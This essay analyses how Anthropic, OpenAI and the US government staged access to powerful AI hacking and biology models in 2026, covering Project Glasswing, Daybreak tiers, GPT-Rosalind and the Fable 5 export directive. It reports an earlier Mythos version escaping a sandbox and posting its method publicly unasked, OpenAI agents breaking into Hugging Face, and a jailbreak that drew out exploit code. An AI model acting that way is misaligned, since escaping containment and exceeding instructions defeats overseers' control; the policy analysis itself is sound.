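In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasted this with the "amorphous fear" behind the GPT-2 delay, and argued that anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos to attack essentially all the world's software. That claim is probably too strong, given the tests Mythos failed, but the contrast with GPT-2 is fair.

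No existing rule required the restriction. Anthropic concluded under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks, that the risks remained low, and it decided separately to withhold the model. It said the restriction on models of this class would end once safeguards could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how reliable those safeguards had to be. ACIP's 1999 threshold for hepatitis A rates was clearer, because anyone could check which states met it.

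The system card also describes reckless behaviour by earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told it to escape from a sandbox and message a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for the limited release, but a small first group also made sense for the partners' protection, because Anthropic was still discovering the model's faults.

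### Who got access, and on what terms

The launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the others as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. All could use the model only for defence, which included searching their own code and open-source code for flaws, testing finished programs without seeing the source code, and staging attacks on their own systems.

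Anthropic monitored this use with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. They flagged clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms, riskier dual-use work such as building exploits, and everyday work such as finding flaws. Anthropic did not have them block requests, because defenders sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Protection against misuse therefore depended mostly on choosing trustworthy partners.

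Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent and $125 per million received. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Participants could use the credits to fix flaws as well as find them, but the cash for software maintainers was small compared with the credits. That balance now looks questionable, because finding flaws turned out to be easier than fixing them.

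Anthropic planned to have professional reviewers check the most serious flaws it found itself before it reported them to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. It would publish the details no later than 135 days after the report. The delay gives maintainers time to write a fix and users time to install it.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first update on the programme. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

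Anthropic published a count for each stage of its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 (62% of those checked) as high or critical. In April, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of a sample of 198 reports.

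Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives totals of 1,596 reported and 97 fixed across all severities. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would rise as maintainers finished the slower repairs.

Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

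By November, about six months after the May reports, there had been few further fixes. The table combines figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Anthropic's open-source findings | Late August to early September | 2 November |
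|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Garrity called the November result a "staggering failure", but comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is too harsh because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger contained 4,866 flaws that maintainers knew about but had not fixed, 193 that Anthropic had yet to report, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, down from about 6% in May, so repairs were falling behind even on this fairer measure.

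The true number of fixes is probably higher. Garrity found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, twice the number of fixes listed in Anthropic's ledger. He also thinks duplicates build up because other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports are waiting. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out anything that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products.

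So the public figures mostly describe the volunteer part of the programme. Companies repairing their own code seem to have moved much faster. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model with no such restriction. Those flaws may have been less serious, and Anthropic's count is not directly comparable with the ledger. But the difference suggests that having someone available to fix a flaw matters more than having the most powerful model to find it.

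Checking the findings was another bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company's new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Poireault writes that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

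This moves the work to people who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. Curl is only one project, but the share he confirmed is far below the 94% of expert-reviewed findings that proved real.

### How access widened after April

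On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies this step as urgent because the company expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months, and some might release them without protections. It does not cite any new safeguard against misuse as a reason, although the new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

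Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This selection resembles ACIP's 1999 choice of states more than its 1996 list of risk groups, because the aim was to prevent the most harm overall.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, it said it had them and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this change had happened.

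Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When classifiers in Fable 5 detect a request about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards. Unlike the people who became eligible for the vaccine later, the public got a version with the riskiest functions blocked.

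Anthropic supported the decision with test results. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any forbidden request. One external partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

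This was evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic did not wait for defenders to finish their repairs. Less than three weeks earlier, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported. That choice is reasonable if the classifiers work, because Fable 5 should then give an attacker little more help than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic reports in its system card that the two models performed similarly on hacking tests. If the classifiers fail, attackers could use Fable 5 to exploit flaws that have not yet been fixed.

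Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests from ordinary users, and at first they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. On average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. Anthropic also staged Fable 5's availability to subscribers, but because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity to meet demand, not because of misuse.

A US government directive interrupted access to both models in June, and Anthropic later restored it. On 21 August, Anthropic widened access again by letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, without talking to the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert cannot steer the model towards writing an exploit. The distinction is sensible, but a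 list of unpatched flaws would also help an attacker who managed to scan someone else's code. Anthropic committed a further $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching.

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals. The merged programme had three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Existing Glasswing members moved into a tier called Specialized Access. Security teams could now apply for the tier that suited their work, and the safeguard at this stage was verifying users.

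Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed the same pattern in November. The public gets the version with safeguards, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for the other. Scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* help explain why the company now verifies users across several models. On one hacking test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, from a cheaper and more widely available line of models, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Restricting one especially dangerous model is only a temporary solution if the next widely available model can do the same things.

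### Objections to how Anthropic chose

All eleven launch partners were American, and ten of them were large companies. Anthropic argues that the partners' software runs much of the world's computing, so repairing it protects billions of people who never use the model. This argument is convincing for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but less so for a bank such as JPMorganChase, whose repairs mainly protect the bank and its customers. It also doesn't cover flaws in software that small organisations wrote for themselves. The June expansion addressed part of the objection. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

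Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's claims. At launch, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Garrity was struck by how little evidence there was and wondered whether the project was an "overhyped marketing campaign". Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints of documents describing some of the flaws. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can confirm that it existed in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, a hash proves nothing about the contents, and the files could be empty.

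The results from Mozilla and the UK's AI Security Institute are better evidence that the model was as capable as Anthropic said. The record of repairs is harder to check. Anthropic opened a public ledger on 22 May but did not update it until early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity also noted in November that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed flaws before attackers could use them.

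A third complaint is that a single company decided who would be protected first. Anthropic consulted the US government, and suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this kind of work. Yet under the October programme, security teams still apply to Anthropic. ACIP also strongly influences who gets a vaccine, but it votes in public and doesn't make the vaccine itself. Anthropic had a practical case for acting alone in April, when it had a dangerous model and no suitable body existed. That case gets weaker the longer the arrangement lasts. OpenAI's broader programme for verified users gives defenders another place to apply, but OpenAI also decides for itself who gets access.

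Finally, restriction can be good for business. Restricting Mythos brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity and close ties with some of the world's largest companies, which would pay for the model once their credits ran out. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offered participants the model through their cloud services. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic from competitors as well as keeping dangerous skills from spreading.

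On the other hand, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model, and then launched Fable 5 at less than half of Mythos Preview's price. Some independent observers accepted its reasons from the start, including the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Commercial and safety motives both favoured restricting the model in April, so we cannot tell from the decision which mattered more. A better test would be a case where the two conflict, such as a profitable release that Anthropic delays because its safeguards are not ready.

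## OpenAI's verified access for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026 and is now called Daybreak, invites people who defend computer systems to apply and prove who they are. For Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic picked the first organisations to use its model. OpenAI also runs a stricter programme for biologists, built around a model called GPT-Rosalind.

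### From the February pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI started the pilot on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. The company had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to watch for suspicious activity. These safeguards also hindered people doing honest work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it can be hard to tell defensive requests from harmful ones. Under the pilot, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and OpenAI invited a few organisations to use more permissive models. It also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

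On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For users in the highest tiers, it also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with extra training for security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), this model could check compiled software for flaws or signs of malware without the source code.

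GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less often and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5. By then, verified users of the ordinary model could also analyse compiled software, a function OpenAI had introduced for its top tiers in April. Access had apparently expanded to a much larger group in about three weeks, similar to the way vaccine advice widened.

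OpenAI has been slower to share its specialised models. In June, only about 30 partners had an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to CyberMaterial. On 10 August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and made a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Red. Days earlier, it had delayed its next general model, Astra, which had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

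OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Its researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were new. The Linux exploits would let an attacker who already had ordinary access to a machine take full control of it. The total was more than five times what researchers had achieved in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the best models for this work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI was starting with a small number of approved Red customers and planned to add the rest over the following weeks.

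### One request at each level

By late 2026 there were four levels of access, counting the separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The table summarises OpenAI's guide to the programme.

| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not the newest |
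| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's most capable security model |

Suppose a hospital's IT worker finds an unfamiliar program on a server and wants to know whether it is malicious. OpenAI's lists of intended uses suggest roughly what would happen at each level.

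With standard access, the model could help the worker review the hospital's own code and plan its defences. It might refuse to analyse the suspicious program, because OpenAI lists malware analysis only for the higher tiers. The request alone does not show whether it comes from the hospital worker or from a criminal who wants to improve the program.

With Blue access, the model could analyse the program, help work out what it had done, and write rules for detecting copies on other machines. If the program had got in through a known flaw, the model could also help check that a patch had closed it. This would probably be enough for the hospital, and OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most security teams.

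A Red customer could also build a working exploit for the same flaw and run it against the hospital's systems to see how far an intruder could get. The hospital would have to authorise the test and would probably hire a security company to run it. If that company also had access to GPT-6 Cyber, it could use that stronger model to look for flaws that nobody had yet found.

The step from Blue to Red is much larger than the step from standard access to Blue, at least for the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on advanced tasks such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Proving one's identity therefore unlocks much everyday defensive work but very little of the most dangerous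 material.

One of OpenAI's published examples shows how permissive Red can be. The user asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use such a tool to take over their accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer Astra and GPT-6.2 models they have the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI says it is working on extending their access to Astra.

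### Checks before and after approval

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. In April this meant sending a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed (Willison, 2026). Applicants also need a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. OpenAI then reviews the application and can still refuse it. Approved users normally have to switch on the reduced safeguards themselves.

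Organisations seeking access describe their security work and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. In April the company promised "clear, objective criteria", but assessing the wider benefit to cybersecurity is a matter of judgement, and so to some extent is assessing the risks. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee access. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through their own software must also send requests from internet addresses they have registered in advance.

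After approval, OpenAI monitors use and holds customers to legal promises about what they will do. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI does not explain in its guide how it investigates suspected misuse, what would lead it to withdraw access, or whether users could appeal. Users can lose access if they ignore the security requirements, which gave existing individual users until 1 October to get a hardware key.

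### OpenAI's case against a small closed group

In its April announcement, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This position contrasted clearly with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though the announcement did not name Anthropic.

OpenAI argues that keeping defenders waiting would waste time they need, because attackers can already use AI. Existing models help find flaws, and OpenAI expected other developers to offer many capable models soon, including open-weight ones. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published in October, calls this period a "defender's window" that will close when advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

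OpenAI also argues that the danger depends on the user as well as the model. If a developer can check who someone is and watch what they do, it can give them more freedom than other users. This lets in small teams that a developer choosing fifty partners would probably never have heard of. OpenAI also learns more from a larger group about how people use its models and where the safeguards fail.

There is some evidence that wide access gets flaws repaired. By mid-April, OpenAI credited Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes patches, with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 serious flaws. Like the patches that Anthropic's business customers made with Opus 4.7, this suggests that people repair software faster when they can use the tools on their own code. But it mainly supports giving many people a good scanner, and is weaker evidence about how many should have a model that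 will write almost any exploit.

OpenAI has also limited its most permissive models to a fairly small group. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had joined the programme by 16 April. Eight of the 17 were banks or investment firms, and five of the 17 had also been launch partners in Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The two developers differed more on the middle tier, because OpenAI let individual defenders apply months before Anthropic opened its programme to applications from security teams. Google now has a similar scheme that gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual safeguards on hacking.

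### GPT-Rosalind and biodefence

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April for research in biology and drug discovery. The model can review scientific papers, analyse genetic data and plan experiments. In one test on unpublished RNA sequences, OpenAI and the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics compared its results with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what the sequences would do, and around the 84th percentile at designing new ones.

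Only US business customers could apply at first, but OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), these organisations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff in a secure environment. Laboratories at US universities can apply separately through the scientist who leads them.

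OpenAI divides approved organisations into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading papers, analysing data and interpreting laboratory protocols. Research covers more advanced biology and requires a further review. Only a limited number of Research organisations have the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, presumably because it has examined Research applicants more closely.

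Each tier has its own biological safeguards, but OpenAI's guide does not list the subjects they block. A full list might help someone looking for gaps in the safeguards, but without one, an applicant working on a dangerous virus cannot easily tell in advance whether the model will be useful.

Organisations that do not need GPT-Rosalind can apply for wider use of OpenAI's general models in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* collects details about applicants and their planned work. Anyone can use a free plugin that connects the general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. OpenAI therefore restricts GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model, more tightly than the plugin.

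A separate programme, Rosalind Biodefense, is for trusted developers and public health teams who are building defences with the model. OpenAI lists early detection, diagnostics, outbreak response and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs among its priorities. OpenAI pays the access costs of the teams it approves, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI moves a specialized life sciences model into public-interest use*. Of OpenAI's programmes, Rosalind Biodefense comes closest to prioritising those with the most urgent defensive need.

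### Why biologists need a different kind of check

A security team can often show that it has permission to test a system, because an outsider can check that its company owns the servers or has a contract to test them. A virus species has no comparable owner who could give a biologist permission to study how it spreads, so OpenAI has to judge the purpose of the research and rely on the biologist's institution to supervise it.

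An individual can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for GPT-Rosalind, probably because of how people in each field work. A freelance security researcher can do useful work alone with a laptop. Most biologists who could use GPT-Rosalind's results need a laboratory, which usually belongs to an organisation with safety rules and managers. Having the organisation apply makes someone other than the user responsible for how the model is used.

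OpenAI's check is also only as good as the institution's own supervision. A university may have excellent safety rules and still know little about what one researcher asks a model. A mistake in biology could be harder to correct than one in cybersecurity, because medical countermeasures take much longer to develop than software patches.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest customers

A vetted account is worth stealing because it can do things an ordinary one cannot. OpenAI's main defence is the hardware key. Individuals who enrol can no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by text message, so a thief who tricks them into revealing one cannot use it to get in. Organisations follow separate rules, and in May they could instead declare that their own sign-in system resisted such tricks. None of this helps much if an attacker already controls the computer an approved user is working on.

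Reselling is harder to prevent because the account holder cooperates. OpenAI forbids customers from selling or sharing access, or relaying outsiders' requests. To enforce that rule, it has to notice when an account's activity no longer fits its owner, which may be difficult when the owner is a security company whose ordinary work is attacking many different systems.

In April OpenAI warned that it might see less of what users were doing when they reached its models through another company's platform. Four months later it offered both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud service (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Many security teams already use that service, so the decision makes sense commercially and for defence, but it makes good monitoring by Amazon and its customers more important.

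Identity checks protect least against misuse by verified users. An employee of an approved company could pass the checks and then use the model to attack a rival. In one example from OpenAI's May announcement, a user asks GPT-5.5-Cyber to test an exploit on a named live website, and it prepares the attack, although the published request doesn't show that the user has permission. The model with the lower level of access declined the request.

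Knowing users' names may still help OpenAI deter misuse, because it could help investigators trace an attack to a real person or company. The risk of being traced is the strongest deterrent for employees with careers to lose. It would matter much less to someone working for a hostile government, or to a criminal using an identity document bought from someone else.

A model may overstep its instructions even when its user is honest and properly vetted. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, it was still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but the company acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It encouraged customers to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions and to keep the models away from live systems and the open internet. OpenAI's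 *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained the model of that name to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

### Independent researchers and poorer countries

Red has become harder for independent researchers to get. In August OpenAI said approved individuals could have either tier, but by late 2026 it accepted applications for Red only from organisations and gave individuals access only as an exception. A freelancer who finds serious flaws for a living may therefore have a weaker tool than a junior employee at a large bank.

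O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that this protects companies with money for security contracts and leaves out the volunteers who write the open-source software those companies depend on. The volunteers still receive the flood of reports that the new models produce. The criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber but less so for the programme as a whole, because volunteers can apply for Blue, and by April OpenAI had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects.

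OpenAI made its largest effort to stop cost from excluding users on 3 September, when it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. That is a hundred times the value of the credits it offered in February. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* covers the United States and other countries. Some of the $1 billion is presumably the price of using OpenAI's own models, so the commitment may cost the company much less. Training and support may help organisations with few security staff more than access does.

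People in poorer countries face several smaller obstacles that add up. A paid plan and a hardware key, minor expenses for a security professional in London, may be significant for a volunteer in Lagos. The gap is wider in biology. Business customers outside the United States waited almost five months for GPT-Rosalind, and the route for university laboratories still covers only American ones. A laboratory in Kenya would need a business agreement with OpenAI before it could apply. This limit is awkward because the technology is meant to help detect outbreaks, which can begin anywhere.

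### What applicants have to reveal

Vetting requires people to give up some privacy, and a few legitimate researchers have good reasons to refuse. Someone who studies a government's spyware, for instance, may not want a company to hold a copy of their passport alongside a record of their work. Some drug users were similarly reluctant to disclose their drug use to get vaccinated against hepatitis A.

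A different worry for companies is that a thief or dishonest employee could exploit any records OpenAI keeps of their use of these models. When a company searches its systems with one, its requests and the model's answers may describe flaws it has not yet fixed. But to catch misuse, OpenAI needs to see what customers are doing, so Daybreak does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no such records, as standard.

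OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict for GPT-6 Cyber. Customers with zero data retention can use the model if they also set up a system called Private Safety Processing. If the system lets OpenAI detect dangerous requests without keeping a readable copy of everything else, it would remove one of the better reasons for a careful company not to use the model.

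## Governments deciding who gets a model first

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first users of their restricted models themselves. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions. President Trump set up a voluntary system for previewing powerful models on 2 June. Before it was ready, his officials intervened twice to control who could use a new model.

### The executive order of 2 June

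Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. Because the order considers only hacking ability, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into software.

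Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have a model before the public did.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks whether a review needs 30 days or whether this was "simply the period that proved negotiable". The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, so bargaining probably played a part.

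The NSA's assessments are a compulsory part of the system, and the agency need not tell developers the results (Breaking Defense, 2026). The label has no direct legal consequences, since Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require licences or advance approval. But the order also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so a company that disputes its label, or a hospital missing from the list of partners, would have to find another law to rely on.

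Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse would coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches. The clearinghouse could be useful because duplicate reports piled up during Project Glasswing and maintainers could not keep pace.

### The directive on Fable 5

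On the evening of 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off all users.

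The dispute concerned a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. This was a failure, because Anthropic had meant its safeguards to block such requests. But when Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

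Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and the government's public defence did not address it. S&P Global quotes Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, as saying the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on "a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the recall is hard to justify on the public evidence.

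The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Lawfare initially wrote that export law gave the order a plausible basis, because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country.

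Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful once Bloomberg had published the letter. Officials had cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model online exports anything, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude finished programs even though engineers can partly reconstruct source code from them. A lawsuit of 23 June raised whether access is an export, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide.

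On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. They lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks away. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models but did not explain what had changed.

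Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The model the public got back was therefore slightly safer and slightly less useful. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

The directive was a poor example of staged release because it restricted access by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether people need a model or would misuse it. As written, it barred a British hospital from using Fable 5 but did not bar an American criminal from doing so.

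A better test might resemble the one Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's method would have scored very low on added ability. Officials using this test would at least have had to compare Fable 5 with other models before acting.

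### OpenAI's limited launch of Sol

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that there were about 20. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but the government had just taken a rival's best model off the market, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

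Sol's hacking ability had not reached the level OpenAI classes as critical. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, which Chrome is built on, it found bugs and pieces of exploits but did not build a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI still thought a phased release was sensible, because tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

Before the announcement, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. Human testers kept attacking the safeguards during the preview. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the safeguards interfered with partners' ordinary work. CAISI ran its own evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

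The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. Neither side appears to have published those concerns, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review improved the model.

Thirteen days may be enough to find a weakness in a safeguard, but Glasswing had already shown that defenders need longer to repair their software. The Sol preview therefore makes more sense as a final safety check than as a head start for defenders.

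### The framework in December 2026

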